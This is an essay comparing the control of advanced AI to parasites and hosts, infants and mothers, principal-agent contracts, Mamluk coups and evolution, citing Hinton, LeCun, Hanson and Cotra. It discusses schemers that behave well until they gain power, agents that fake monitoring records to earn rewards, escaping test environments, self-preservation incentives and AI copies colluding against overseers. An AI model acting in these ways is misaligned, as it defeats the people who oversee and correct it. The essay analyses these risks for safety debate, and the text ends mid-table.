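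He suggests that a host with a big enough brain can "outcompute" the parasite. The human record has other possible explanations. For example, few predators now eat people, so a parasite gains little by making them easier to catch. Rabies seems to count against his suggestion, because the virus produces a coordinated pattern of agitation, salivation and fear of water even in humans. But people almost never pass rabies to each other, so the pattern is probably a side effect of what the virus does in other animals.

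### Toxoplasma in rodents and people

*Toxoplasma gondii* is the parasite people most often cite as controlling mammals, including humans. This single-celled organism can infect almost any warm-blooded animal but reproduces sexually only in the gut of cats. It therefore benefits when an infected rat approaches cats.

*Predator Cat Odors Activate Sexual Arousal Pathways* (House, Vyas and Sapolsky, 2011) argues that the effect is precise. Infected rats approached the cat odours that rats normally avoid, and the infection changed activity in the brain areas that produce the normal defensive response. The paper also states that infection does not alter how rats respond to the odour of other predators, or how they perform on tests of smell, fear and anxiety. If that is right, the parasite changes one specific response in a mammal's brain.

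The switch looks much broader, at least in mice. *Neuroinflammation-Associated Aspecific Manipulation of Mouse Predator Fear by Toxoplasma gondii* (Boillat, Hammoudi and colleagues, 2020) reports a long series of tests on infected and uninfected male mice, with 7 to 37 mice in each group. Infected mice spent more time on the exposed arms of a raised maze, walked up to an experimenter's hand and touched it, and spent more time near an anaesthetised rat (rats also prey on mice).

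The odour tests were the most informative. When bobcat urine was the only odour available, infected mice were clearly attracted to it. When they could choose between bobcat, fox, guinea pig and their own odour, they spent more time near the fox and guinea pig odours than uninfected mice did, and showed no particular interest in the bobcat odour. In an experiment that offered only cat odour, a general loss of caution could therefore look like a specific attraction to cats. Behaviour changed more in mice with more parasite cysts in their brains, which suggests that inflammation is responsible.

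The inflammation account also has difficulties. Ingram, Goodrich and colleagues found that mice still lacked their aversion to cat urine after clearing most of the parasites (*Mice Infected with Low-Virulence Strains of Toxoplasma gondii Lose Their Innate Aversion*, 2013). The 2021 review *Behavioral biology of Toxoplasma gondii infection* notes that an anti-inflammatory drug weakens the behavioural effects, but that researchers have also reversed them by blocking molecular changes in small regions of the brain. The review suggests that the effect may be specific in some host species and general in others, which would fit the difference between House's rats and Boillat's mice.

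Either way, the parasite biases behaviour without directing it. A mouse that has lost its fear of foxes may well be eaten by one, and *Toxoplasma* can't reproduce sexually in a fox. If the change outlasts most of the infection, as Ingram and colleagues found, the parasite isn't adjusting the mouse's behaviour as it goes along.

The evidence in humans is weaker. Sugden, Moffitt and colleagues (2016), in *Is Toxoplasma Gondii Infection Related to Brain and Behavior Impairments in Humans?*, tested the blood of 837 New Zealanders aged 38, from a group that researchers had followed since early childhood. Antibodies showed that 236 of them had been infected. The table gives some of the 27 outcomes. The last column gives the probability, after adjusting for sex, of a difference at least that large if infection had no effect.

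| Outcome | Infected (236) | Not infected (601) | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schizophrenia | 3.4% | 2.7% | 0.54 |
| Major depression in the past year | 14.8% | 15.4% | 0.98 |
| Suicide attempt since age 32 | 3.4% | 1.3% | 0.06 |
| Any criminal conviction | 29.7% | 22.7% | 0.36 |
| Average IQ | 98.8 | 100.6 | 0.12 |
| Words recalled after a delay, out of 15 | 8.8 | 9.3 | 0.04 |

The two groups' personalities, as rated by people who knew them well, were practically the same. Of 14 measures of mental performance, only delayed word recall differed significantly at the usual 0.05 level. With 14 independent tests and no real effect, the chance of at least one such result would be about 51%, so the difference in recall is very weak evidence of an effect.

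The study can't rule out a link with rare conditions, though. Only eight infected people had schizophrenia, and the estimated odds ratio of 1.31 had a plausible range of 0.55 to 3.12, which includes the 2.7 from an earlier analysis that combined 38 studies. People without usable blood results were also more likely to have schizophrenia, so the sample missed some of the most relevant cases.

Other studies have found differences in personality, often in opposite directions for men and women. *Beyond Latency*, a 2025 review, describes two studies in which infected men were more suspicious and less bound by rules, while infected women were warmer and less suspicious. *Toxoplasma gondii and suicidal behaviour* describes a study of 1,000 healthy adults that linked infection to reactive aggression in women and to impulsive sensation-seeking in men up to age 60. These are all correlations, and less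 careful people may be more likely to catch the parasite. *Probable neuroimmunological link between Toxoplasma and cytomegalovirus infections and personality changes* (Novotná, Hanusova and colleagues, 2005) also raises the possibility that such changes are by-products of infection that don't benefit the parasite, which seems likely because domestic cats don't eat people.

### What people have instead of natural selection

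Parasites evolved their control over hosts through natural selection. Those whose hosts happened to behave in useful ways left more offspring, and over many generations this produced venoms that nobody designed. This is the most encouraging part of the comparison for optimists, because it means that a party can steer something far more complex than itself without understanding it.

But the process needed conditions that people may not have with AI. It needed an enormous number of attempts, nearly all of which could fail without ending the lineage, and a target that stayed much the same. Animals have used the same few signalling chemicals for hundreds of millions of years, and Del Giudice thinks this stability made it easier for parasites to evolve ways of exploiting them. AI companies release new models every few months, so a method that steers one model may not work on its successor. And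 people can't learn from a long run of failures if a single failure could let a system take control permanently.

Unlike parasites, people can also plan, decide what they want and change their minds. Training is a kind of selection that runs far faster than evolution. Developers can intervene inside a model much as the wasp does inside the cockroach's brain, and researchers already change what models write by adding to their internal activity as they run. Hosts evolved defences because those that resisted left more offspring. An AI system would have no such history unless its training rewarded resistance. Developers can try to avoid rewarding it, although they might do so by accident.

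Of these advantages, access to the model's internals matters most, and it lasts only while people control the computers the model runs on and the model cannot stop them. People are not much like parasites, but the wasp's success seems to have depended less on intelligence than on getting to the brain first.

### What pessimists can take from the same cases

Parasites and pathogens also support the pessimists. Covid did its damage without any intelligence, so an AI system need not be smarter than people to do a great deal of harm. Buntz (2026) reports in *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* that Hinton described a new kind of computer worm, from research at the University of Toronto, at a conference in August 2026. An ordinary worm looks for the same security flaw on every machine, but this one uses language models to look for new flaws, so it can keep spreading without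 superhuman intelligence.

The evidence on host defences is more troubling for optimists. Parasites do best against animals with small brains and simple signals, and complex manipulation seems to disappear as the host's brain gets larger. If the reason resembles the one Del Giudice proposes, the weaker party's chances get worse as the capability gap grows, which is close to what Hinton says. Optimists' examples would then come mainly from cases where the gap is small.

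People can also be the host in this comparison. Egan reports in *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive* that Hinton has suggested AI systems might one day control people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with sweets. Human approval is a fairly simple signal. Developers who train a model on people's ratings of its answers reward whatever raises those ratings, including flattery and convincing mistakes. Field reports that Hinton made a similar point in Toronto in November 2026, saying that producing answers people like is not the same as pursuing the goals they intended. The defences in Del Giudice's table have rough counterparts here, such as using several independent checks instead of one score, and these also take time and money.

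### The infant and its mother

Hinton's one exception to his rule is a baby controlling its mother. In *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025), he says that evolution "put a huge amount of work" into making this possible. A mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying, her hormones reward her for looking after it, and she cares about it.

In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton began to propose that people build AI that cares about them as a mother cares about her baby. Technology companies picture AI as a brilliant assistant that does what the boss says, and he thinks this will fail once the assistant is much smarter than the boss. TechCentral.ie (2026) quotes him as wanting "AI mothers rather than AI assistants", because you can fire an assistant but "you can't fire your mother". According to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must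 convince AI*, he showed a slide at a Toronto conference that year saying that such an AI would want people to realise their "full but rather limited potential".

But a baby doesn't control its mother in the sense of setting limits she can't override. A mother who takes her baby to be vaccinated goes ahead however loudly it screams. Crying works because she already wants the baby to be well, and she decides how to respond. Hinton's proposal is therefore a plan for living safely with AI that people don't control, and he more or less says so. He told Zhao that a much smarter AI could take over if it wanted to, so the task is to make sure it doesn't want to. He also expects only other caring AIs could restrain one that went wrong.

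Hinton's plan to give AI maternal instincts has to work even if the AI can rewrite its own code. He argues that most mothers would refuse to switch off their maternal instincts because they know it would be bad for the child, and that a caring AI would refuse for the same reason. This is a good argument if developers get the care right, but by the same reasoning, an AI whose care was slightly wrong would protect the mistake. Egan reports that Hinton is not sure how anyone could build such instincts.

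### Why mothers and infants disagree

Even between a real mother and her baby, evolution did not produce complete agreement. The biologist Robert Trivers explained why in a 1974 paper, "Parent-Offspring Conflict". A mother is equally related to all her children. A baby is fully related to itself but shares, on average, only half its genes with a full brother or sister. Suppose some extra milk improves this baby's prospects by *B* and reduces those of a future full sibling by *C*. Natural selection then favours different limits in each of them:

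- the mother should give the milk as long as *B* > *C*
- the baby should demand it as long as *B* > *C*/2

If the milk raises this baby's chance of survival by 10 percentage points and lowers the sibling's by 8, both mother and baby should favour it. If it lowers the sibling's chance by 15 points, the baby should still demand it, because 10 is more than half of 15, but the mother should refuse. If it lowers the sibling's chance by 25 points, neither should favour it. With a half-sibling, the baby's threshold drops from half the sibling's loss to a quarter, so mother and baby disagree over a wider range.

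Trivers used this to explain why young mammals and their mothers fight over weaning. An infant can't take milk from its mother by force, so it relies on signals such as crying. Infants that exaggerate their need sometimes get more milk, and mothers who can tell when a cry is exaggerated do better than those who can't. Mother and infant therefore compete over a signal, much like parasites and hosts do.

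David Haig, an evolutionary biologist, extended the idea to pregnancy in a 1993 paper, "Genetic Conflicts in Human Pregnancy". Early on, cells from the placenta, which grows from the embryo, invade the arteries that supply the womb and break down the muscle that would let the mother narrow them. The placenta also releases hormones that make her body respond less to insulin, so more sugar stays in her blood and more reaches the fetus. Her body makes more insulin to compensate, and if it can't make enough, she develops gestational diabetes.

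Haig interprets this as a conflict between mother and fetus over the mother's blood sugar, although both usually benefit from a healthy birth. The fetus has the most influence while it can act directly on its mother's blood supply and hormones. After birth, it can influence her only by signaling, and she can refuse to respond.

This makes Hinton's exception weaker than it sounds. The infant's influence is partial, and it exists because the mother has a genetic stake in the infant's survival, which an AI system would not have in ours. Some critics, including Harrison Dupré in *Mommy Issues*, question whether a "maternal instinct" exists at all. Maternal care certainly has a biological basis, but the anthropologist Sarah Hrdy has documented many societies in which mothers without enough support abandoned newborns. A designer who copied human mothers faithfully would also copy this tendency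 to abandon infants when support is lacking.

Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who created the ImageNet image database, which helped start the current wave of AI, rejects the comparison entirely. She told CNN in 2025 that it was "the wrong way to frame it", and that nobody should give up their dignity, whether asked to or by choice. At the August 2026 conference, where she appeared with Hinton, she called AI "a tool" and asked for "science, not science fiction" in the debate.

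Her first objection, about what people should accept, is serious because Hinton's best outcome leaves adults in the position of babies, but it doesn't show that people will have a better option. Her second objection, that AI is a tool, would if correct mean that AI doesn't belong among these cases, because a tool has no aims for anyone to steer. But the word "tool" fits a system that waits for instructions better than it fits the agents that had recently escaped their test environments.

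## Institutions, staff and experts: the case that the less capable can stay in charge

Hinton expects a brilliant assistant to stop taking orders once it is much smarter than its boss. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him, disagrees. He argues that politicians and business leaders often employ people smarter than themselves but still make the decisions, and that most of their staff don't want the top job. In a post quoted by The Decoder, he wrote that people will design AI to be like "the supersmart-but-non-dominating staff member". At Nvidia's annual conference in March 2025, he said that everyone would have a superintelligent staff and that "we're going to be their boss" (Shibu, *‘We’re Going to Be Their Boss’*, 2025).

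LeCun gave a fuller version in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation about AI in science. He expects that for a long time scientists will work with AI the way a PhD adviser works with a student. The adviser suggests a promising area, and the student comes back with results, sometimes including an idea the adviser had not thought of. LeCun also says that managers who want breakthroughs have to give researchers "a very long leash", because close direction produces only the results everyone expected.

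An adviser on these terms controls the topic and the funding but not the individual steps, and many advisers couldn't follow every step. The adviser can still be in control, as long as the limits on topic and funding would hold against a student who wanted something else. Most students never test those limits, because they want the degree and find the topic interesting. Most staff don't test theirs either, for similar reasons. LeCun's examples therefore mix bosses who enforce limits with bosses whose limits nobody tests. When he argues that AI will lack a drive to dominate, he is predicting that AI won't test its limits. A sceptic will want to know how bosses stay in control when interests conflict.

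In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argues that intelligence gives people less power over each other than the pessimists assume. She notes that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, "isn't a major force in the world". People could also withhold other sources of power from AI systems, such as money, allies and legal rights. But companies have begun to grant some of these. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) mentions that the payments company Stripe has built a framework for financial transactions among AI agents.

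### States and companies

Optimists also have examples with a much larger capability gap than the one between a minister and a clever aide. No individual could run a hospital or design and build an airliner alone, but people create, and try to control, organisations that can. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* (2016) treats such organisations as intelligences that routinely outperform individuals, and lists experiments on small groups. In a 1932 study by Shaw, groups of four solved logic problems much more often than individuals did, and members tended to catch each other's mistakes. In a 1952 study by Taylor and Faust, groups beat individuals at a version of Twenty Questions, but groups of four did no better than pairs.

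These experiments suggest that groups gain a lot from dividing labour and checking for errors, and that the gain can level off quickly. A large company surpasses a person mostly by doing more things at once. An employee or outside specialist can usually explain each of those things, which makes a company easier to question than a system whose individual ideas no one can understand.

Grace tests the argument for AI catastrophe by replacing "AI system" with "corporation". In her version, corporations pursue goals, nobody knows how to give them exactly the goals people have, almost any goal is easier to reach with more power, and corporations can do far more than any individual. If the original argument is sound, this version should show that corporations will take control of the future from humans. Most people instead think that corporations cause serious problems that governments can more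 or less contain.

She anticipates the reply that corporations consist of humans, aren't smart enough, or don't pursue their goals consistently enough. Any of these may be true, but she argues that the argument about AI then has to include them, because capability and imperfect goals are not enough by themselves to cause disaster.

Bowkis (2025), in *Does AI pose an existential risk by default?*, offers states and companies as a direct counterexample to Hinton, but adds that people have controlled these bodies only by getting a similarly powerful body to reward or punish them. States impose sanctions on other states, and the European Union passes laws to make social media companies act against misinformation, though neither always works. Bowkis concludes that people should set AI systems against each other, for example by having two of them debate in front of a human judge. Researchers have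 since tested this idea.

His qualification changes what the example shows. The EU and a social media company are equally capable parties that restrain each other, while people steer one of them. People who want to use an AI system in this way must already have some control over it.

### What it costs to hire someone who knows more

Economists have a theory of how one person can get good work out of another who knows more. They call the party that delegates the *principal* and the party that does the task the *agent*. Michael Jensen and William Meckling set out the costs of delegating in 1976, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises them. The principal spends money on monitoring, the agent spends money on showing that it can be trusted, and some value is still lost because the agent's decisions differ from those the principal would have made.

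The agent's advantage can be hidden information or hidden action. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) illustrates the first with a used-car seller who may know that the car is defective, and the second with a gold miner who may dig hard or take it easy where the mine's owner can't see him.

A small model of hidden action shows how pay can make up for the owner's ignorance. Suppose an owner hires a manager and can't see whether he works. She sees only whether the job seems to have succeeded. The probability of this is 0.8 if he works and 0.4 if he shirks. Working costs him the equivalent of 10. She can offer a bonus *b* for success, but she can't fine him for failure, so his pay never falls below zero. He will work if his expected gain from working is at least as large as his expected gain from shirking:

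0.8*b* − 10 ≥ 0.4*b*, so *b* ≥ 25

With a bonus of 25, his expected pay is 0.8 × 25, or 20. He would have done the work for 10. The other 10 is an *agency rent*, which is the amount above its minimum acceptable pay that an agent earns because the principal can't fully observe the agent.

Now suppose the owner brings in better monitoring, and it exposes half of the shirker's apparent successes. His chance of seeming to succeed falls from 0.4 to 0.2. The bonus only has to satisfy 0.8*b* − 10 ≥ 0.2*b*, so it drops to about 16.7. Expected pay drops to 13.3 and the rent to 3.3. In general, if *p* is the chance of apparent success with effort, *q* the chance without it, and *c* the cost of effort:

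bonus = *c* / (*p* − *q*)

rent = *q* × *c* / (*p* − *q*)

None of these formulas includes a measure of how clever either party is. The owner doesn't need to understand the job if she has a test that good work passes more often than bad work does, and the power to pay or withhold the bonus. For example, a hospital manager with no surgical training can compare surgeons by their patients' survival rates, adjusted for how ill the patients were. This is probably the best argument from economics that the less capable can stay in charge.

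The manager's rent also depends on the rule against fines. If the owner could charge him 10 up front for the job, the manager would still work for the bonus of 25, and his rent would disappear.

The owner's losses are limited because shirking is the worst thing the manager can do. Suppose the job is worth 100 to her on average if he works, 50 if he shirks, and nothing if she hires nobody. With the original monitoring, she gets 100 − 20, or 80. If monitoring became so poor that the necessary bonus cost her more than 50 on average, she would stop offering it, let him shirk and keep the 50, which is still better than hiring nobody.

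### Hanson against Carlier and Davidson

The economist Robin Hanson used this kind of result to argue against Paul Christiano. Christiano had described a future in which AI keeps getting better at producing whatever people can measure. In that future, companies profit by manipulating customers, investors listen to advisers who only persuade them that they are having an impact, and systems that seek influence spread until people can no longer correct them. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson reads this as a prediction that people will lose so much by delegating to more capable agents that they end up worse off than before they had them.

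Hanson finds no evidence in the economics of delegation that delegating gets harder when agents are smarter, other things being equal. Economists have found that it gets harder when outcomes are noisy, when agents hide more, when they are difficult to replace and when they can easily coordinate. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, which Hanson describes as infinitely smart, and the rents these agents earn are still modest. If people delegate twice as much, he would expect them to get about twice the benefit and lose about twice as much to imperfect agents. He imagines a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing people to manage the kingdom, and doubts that the child would do worse with more capable candidates. He says the burden of argument should fall on anyone who thinks AI is radically different.

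Some of the difficulties on Hanson's list may be worse with AI. For example, copies of one model could probably coordinate more easily than human employees. But copying makes agents easier to replace, which should reduce what any of them can demand.

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined the same literature and concluded that it offers little evidence for or against Christiano's scenario. Christiano told them he didn't expect unusually high rents. AI systems could earn ordinary rents, build up influence over time and use it later. Similarly, a palace guard might save part of his generous salary to buy weapons for a coup. The salary includes a rent, but the coup is a separate event that a theory of salaries will not predict.

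They also looked for models in which the principal is less rational than the agent, and found two after a long search and conversations with several contract theorists. A small change in a model's assumptions can also produce a completely different best contract, so findings about one kind of job may not apply to another. Nearly all models in this field assume that a court will enforce the contract. Most also assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do, whereas many stories of AI disaster depend on an action that nobody had foreseen.

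That last assumption weakens Hanson's claim that the models already cover infinitely smart agents. A perfectly rational agent in these models picks the best option from a list written by the economist. The manager can only work or shirk, however rational he is. In real life, a smarter agent is dangerous mainly because it can think of options that aren't on the list.

Hanson replied that real employers also fail to foresee what their employees might do, so economists would have good reason to model such surprises if they caused a large share of real agency problems. Carlier and Davidson responded that the economists they had consulted didn't expect to learn much from such models, because the harm follows almost directly from the assumption that the principal has overlooked something.

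Hanson seems right that employers have coped with a great many surprises. But that evidence comes from the history of employment, not from the theory, and the employers and employees in that history were all human.

### When the agent can reach the monitor

The manager's rent stays modest only while the owner's test separates work from shirking. If he can interfere with the test, the picture changes quickly:

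| Shirker's chance of seeming to succeed | Bonus needed | Expected pay | Rent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 16.7 | 13.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.4 | 25 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 80 | 70 |
| 0.8 | No bonus is enough | – | – |

An owner who knows about the interference will cancel the bonus and accept shirking, because effort adds only 50 to the value of the job and would cost her 80 to get.

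An owner who doesn't know is worse off. She keeps offering 25. The manager shirks, alters the records so that the job seems to succeed 80% of the time, and collects 20 on average. She is left with 50 − 20 = 30 instead of 80, and her records look exactly as they did when he was working.

Faked work might even look better than honest work. If it passes the test 90% of the time, the manager gains 0.1*b* + 10 by faking instead of working, so raising the bonus makes faking more attractive. This version is the most relevant to training AI, because developers have to worry about whether good work scores higher than work that only looks good. The size of the rent doesn't concern them, since they reward a model with a score, which costs them almost nothing.

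If the agent can alter the contract, the owner is no longer guaranteed her minimum of 50. A manager who can sign cheques in her name can take far more than the job is worth, up to everything he has access to. Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, made a similar objection to Hanson. He argued that the theory takes enforcement for granted, and that institutions might not be able to enforce anything against advanced AI.

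Carlier and Davidson think that contracts with AI systems could hold while the systems are about as smart as people, or if other powerful AI systems enforce the contracts. They add that people would stop using AI if they found they couldn't enforce contracts with it. That is reasonable for agents that break agreements openly, but if an agent has altered the records to hide a breach, its users have no reason to stop using it.

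### The king and the heir

Ajeya Cotra, who researches risks from advanced AI, also describes a child choosing a manager, but her version is much less reassuring than Hanson's. In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, she imagines an eight-year-old who inherits a $1 trillion company and has no trusted adult to ask for help. The child has to hire someone to run the company, manage the money and make the decisions a parent would make. Without CVs or references, the child has to choose using whatever interview or trial they can invent.

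Some applicants are *saints*, who really want to look after the child's interests. Others are *sycophants*, who will do whatever pleases the child in the short term, or *schemers*, who want the company for their own purposes and will behave well until they have it.

The child could ask the applicants to explain their strategies, but an eight-year-old can't tell a good strategy from one that only sounds good. Choosing the adult whose decisions are most like the child's own would mean the company is run as an eight-year-old would run it. The child could also let several applicants run the company for a while and keep the one with the best results. But a sycophant can make the results look good, and a schemer can produce good results until the trial ends.

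In the comparison, the child is a developer and the hiring process is training, which judges a model mainly by what it does.

In terms of the worked model, Cotra's child has a test that every applicant passes equally often. Hanson doesn't spell it out, but his child king is better off, because a king usually inherits a court with laws, rival ministers and relatives who will report a thief. So the two children reach different results mostly because the king has other adults to rely on.

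Cotra recognises that optimists and pessimists disagree on this point. Optimists think developers can reward models for reporting each other's misconduct, so that even sycophants would help catch schemers. Pessimists expect that most models would be schemers, which don't care about the reward, and that they would cooperate with each other once they were jointly more powerful than people.

Her comparison leaves out developers' influence over a model's character, since the heir chooses among adults whose characters are already formed. If a model shows signs of scheming while it is still too weak to hide them, developers can change the training.

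People could also lose control to AI systems that aren't scheming against them. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* starts from the expectation that human drivers will become rare once cars drive better than people do. If the same happens with every kind of decision, people will hand over most decisions because AI makes them better. It also gives a sensible counterargument, which is that people don't generally seem to lose power by owning software that is far better than they are at its task. A navigation app makes hundreds of choices on a journey, but its user still picks the destination. It is less clear what happens when people also ask the software what their goals should be.

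### When the soldiers took over

The Mamluks were soldiers whom the sultans of Egypt had bought as slaves and trained for war. In 1250 a group of them killed the sultan Turanshah, who had frustrated and threatened them. *Political Violence and Ideology in Mamluk Society* (Beaumont 2004) describes a badly planned murder. The first attacker failed to kill Turanshah, who then hid in a wooden tower by the Nile. The soldiers set the tower on fire, shot him with arrows and killed him in the river. Mamluks then ruled Egypt and Syria for more than two and a half centuries.

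Beaumont counted how their sultans fared. He separates "real" sultans, who held power, from "mock" sultans, who had only the title:

| | Sultans | Died by murder | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real | 29 | 19 | 66% |
| Mock | 21 | 3 | 14% |
| All | 50 | 22 | 44% |

Most of the mock sultans were young sons of real ones. Commanders put them on the throne while fighting each other over who would replace them, and usually let them live afterwards because they were harmless. Aybak, an army commander, ruled in the name of a six-year-old until he had killed his main rival, and then deposed the boy. A later heir, Uthman, stayed on the throne for less than two months. The chronicler Ibn Taghribirdi explained such failures with the saying "The weapon is present, but the understanding is absent."

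These children look much more like Cotra's heir than Hanson's king. They had a court, but its members were competing to rule in the child's place. The exceptions include some descendants of the sultan Qalawun, who began as figureheads, lost the throne at least once, and returned as adults to hold real power.

The 44% doesn't measure how often servants overthrow their masters. After 1250 the sultans were mostly Mamluks themselves, so most of the murders were between soldiers of similar ability. The servants overthrew the old dynasty once, and historians study them because of it. Using them to estimate how often armed servants take over would be *selection on the outcome*, which means choosing cases because they ended the way one wants to prove. A fair count would also include all the rulers whose guards stayed loyal.

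The Mamluks won because they were armed, trained and acted together, not because they were more intelligent. Their case is evidence that a contract can fail when the agents also enforce it, which bears on the assumption about enforcement that Carlier and Davidson questioned.

Political scientists have started to put this possibility into their models. Gehlbach, in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, describes work with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja on a ruler who may hire a right-hand man, knowing that the man could try to seize power. Three patterns emerge:

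- A weak ruler hires nobody. He would have to share so much to prevent a coup that the help isn't worth it. Idi Amin of Uganda had no regular deputy and often served as his own defence minister.
- Most rulers who do hire choose someone neither too incompetent nor too competent, as Stalin did with Molotov.
- A very able ruler can afford a very able deputy, as Kemal Atatürk could with İsmet İnönü, who later succeeded him as president of Turkey.

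This undercuts Hanson's guess about the twelve-year-old. When the agent can become the principal, a more capable agent may help a strong ruler and endanger a weak one. The danger also grows with the value of holding power, because the agent has more to gain. If the model applies to AI at all, it implies that people who doubt they could win a contest with a system should not employ it. A ruler can follow that rule alone, but a company will find it harder if its competitors are employing such systems.

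### Who checks the experts

The hospital manager who sets limits on surgeons relies on other surgeons to investigate complaints, advise her on what is normal and testify in court when something goes wrong. Company directors rely on auditors, and judges hear experts from both sides. In nearly all the optimists' examples, the less capable person relies on the judgement of someone about as capable as the agent. The main disanalogy with AI is that if AI systems surpass every human at a task, the only available peers are other AI systems.

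Such peers may still be useful, even if they aren't trustworthy in general, as long as they gain more from exposing a fault than from hiding it. But surgeons at rival hospitals have separate careers and reputations to protect, whereas two copies of a model have the same training and probably the same blind spots. A checker from a different developer would be more independent, though not fully if both developers used similar data and training methods.

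Institutions also consist of people, who can be governed because they want to be paid, to go home in the evening and to stay out of prison. A director who orders a crime has to find employees willing to commit it, and any of them might refuse or call a journalist. A general planning a coup has to persuade officers who could be executed if it fails. An organisation staffed by copies of one AI system might have no member who would refuse or report the plan. AI Impacts adds that a fence can keep people in but is much less reliable against something that can travel as software.

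Developers' ability to test a model more closely than any employer can test an employee may make up for some of this.

LeCun's staff comparison is therefore most informative about systems that are better than their users at particular jobs but whose work other people can still judge. It becomes less informative as fewer people can judge the work.

### Agency theory meets AI agents

By 2026, lawyers, economists and computer scientists were applying agency theory to AI systems that plan and act for their users. In Kolt's example, a user tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months, starting with $100,000. This leaves open whether the agent may use any website, how often it must report back, and whether it may hire other agents. Human agents raise the same questions, and legal answers to them have developed over centuries. Kolt argues that the usual solutions of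 incentives, monitoring and enforcement might not work on systems that make decisions nobody can interpret, at great speed and on a huge scale.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* goes further and concludes that incentive pay "has no purchase" on an artificial agent. Conflicts still remain because people can't write down everything they want. An agent told to resolve customers' tickets quickly may close them without solving anything. Giving an agent more freedom saves its user from reviewing each step but increases the number of things that can go wrong.

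*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) argues that a contract is an incentive only if the agent's behaviour changes when the terms change, so designers should measure how much it changes. The paper also suggests rewards that might work on a long-lived assistant, such as a longer tenure, a better reputation or the right to keep its memories. These rewards might make an agent more reliable from day to day, but they might also give it a reason to resist losing them, and staying in existence is one of the sub-goals that worry Hinton.

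Ordinary incentives work well on the companies that sell AI. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) considers a provider that charges by the token, the small unit of text in which models read and write, and so profits from long-winded answers or from secretly using a cheaper model. The paper calculates what share of the result's value a customer should offer instead. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) finds that the problem disappears if the customer can afford an inspection that reveals which model the provider used. Both results fit the worked model closely because the agent is a company that wants money. They show how a customer can keep a provider honest, but the provider still has to control its model by other means.

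A similar gap exists inside teams of AI agents. Rauba and colleagues point out that when one agent assigns tasks to others, each reads material that the supervising agent never sees and may explain its decisions selectively. They recommend remedies from economics, such as better monitoring and tests that separate good agents from bad ones. Those remedies can make hiding things less rewarding, but designers can't use them to learn what the agents want.

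The law is also hard to enforce against AI agents. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reviews work by several legal scholars who think agency law must change before it can deal with AI agents, partly because it is hard to establish what an agent knows or how much authority its user gave it. A court can order a dishonest manager to pay damages, but it generally can't hold an AI agent liable for breaking an agreement. The people or companies behind the agent may still be liable.

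*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) concludes that some agreements need a mechanism that prevents breaches, since compensation can't undo every harm. Before the agent can take an action that affects what the contract protects, it has to supply a mathematical proof that the action respects the contract. A separate program, the Airlock, checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails. Finding a proof can take great ingenuity, but a simple program can check one by following each step.

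This may be the best example so far of a much less capable party setting limits on a more capable one. The checker can do this without understanding the agent's plans, matching its abilities or appealing to its interests. But it must stay out of the agent's reach, like the owner's records in the worked model, and it enforces only what someone has stated formally. A contract protecting the files on a server would probably not have stopped the agent in Christiano's story from inventing a user to vouch for its code, unless the contract's writers had thought of that trick and defined it precisely.

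## Evolution and humans: what one process that produced intelligence shows about another

Rules, contracts and proofs can limit what a powerful agent does, but people need them mostly because the agent may not want what they want. The comparison with evolution is about where an agent's wants come from. Natural selection produced humans by favouring ancestors who left more surviving descendants. But humans want many things besides descendants, and once they understood enough about reproduction, they invented contraception so they could have sex without having children. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued since the 2000s that AI developers could similarly train a system to do one thing and end up with a system that wants another.

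Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the argument again in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Besides birth control, they use the example of sucralose. Sweet food was a good source of energy for early humans, so a taste for it spread. Their descendants kept the taste and made a sweetener that provides almost no energy. Someone who knew only what selection had favoured could hardly have predicted that. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI engineers are in a similar position, because the link between what they train a system to do and what it comes to care about is complicated and may be impossible to predict even in principle.

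### What selection favours

Selection favours *inclusive genetic fitness*, which measures how well an individual's genetic variants spread, both through its own children and through help to relatives who are likely to carry the same variants. As Yudkowsky explains in *Thou Art Godshatter*, people share 95% of their genes with chimpanzees, but only variation within a breeding population matters, and by that measure a sister is one-half related.

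Trivers's account of weaning applies a rule that the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964. Selection favours helping a relative when

*r* × *B* > *C*

where *r* is how closely the two are related, *B* is the number of extra children the relative has as a result, and *C* is the number the helper gives up. Selection would therefore favour a woman having one child fewer to help her sister raise three more, since 0.5 × 3 is more than 1.

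Hardly anyone makes family decisions by trying to maximise fitness, and nobody could have before biologists worked out the concept in the twentieth century. Yudkowsky adds that an agent who tried to maximise fitness without detailed knowledge of what makes reproduction succeed would "fall flat on its face". Hunger, lust and love of one's children led people to survive and reproduce without that knowledge. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who helped found modern evolutionary psychology in the late 1980s, described people as carrying out adaptations rather than maximising fitness. Few people arguing about AI dispute this point.

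### Two ways to map evolution onto AI

To apply any of this to AI, one has to decide what corresponds to what. Natural selection corresponds to training, which usually means *gradient descent*, a procedure that measures the error in a model's output and slightly adjusts each of the model's numbers to reduce it. Human desires correspond to the aims a model acts on. The genome is harder to place, and people who disagree about the comparison often place it differently:

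| In evolution | If the genome is like the model | If the genome is like the training setup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Developers trying out different setups |
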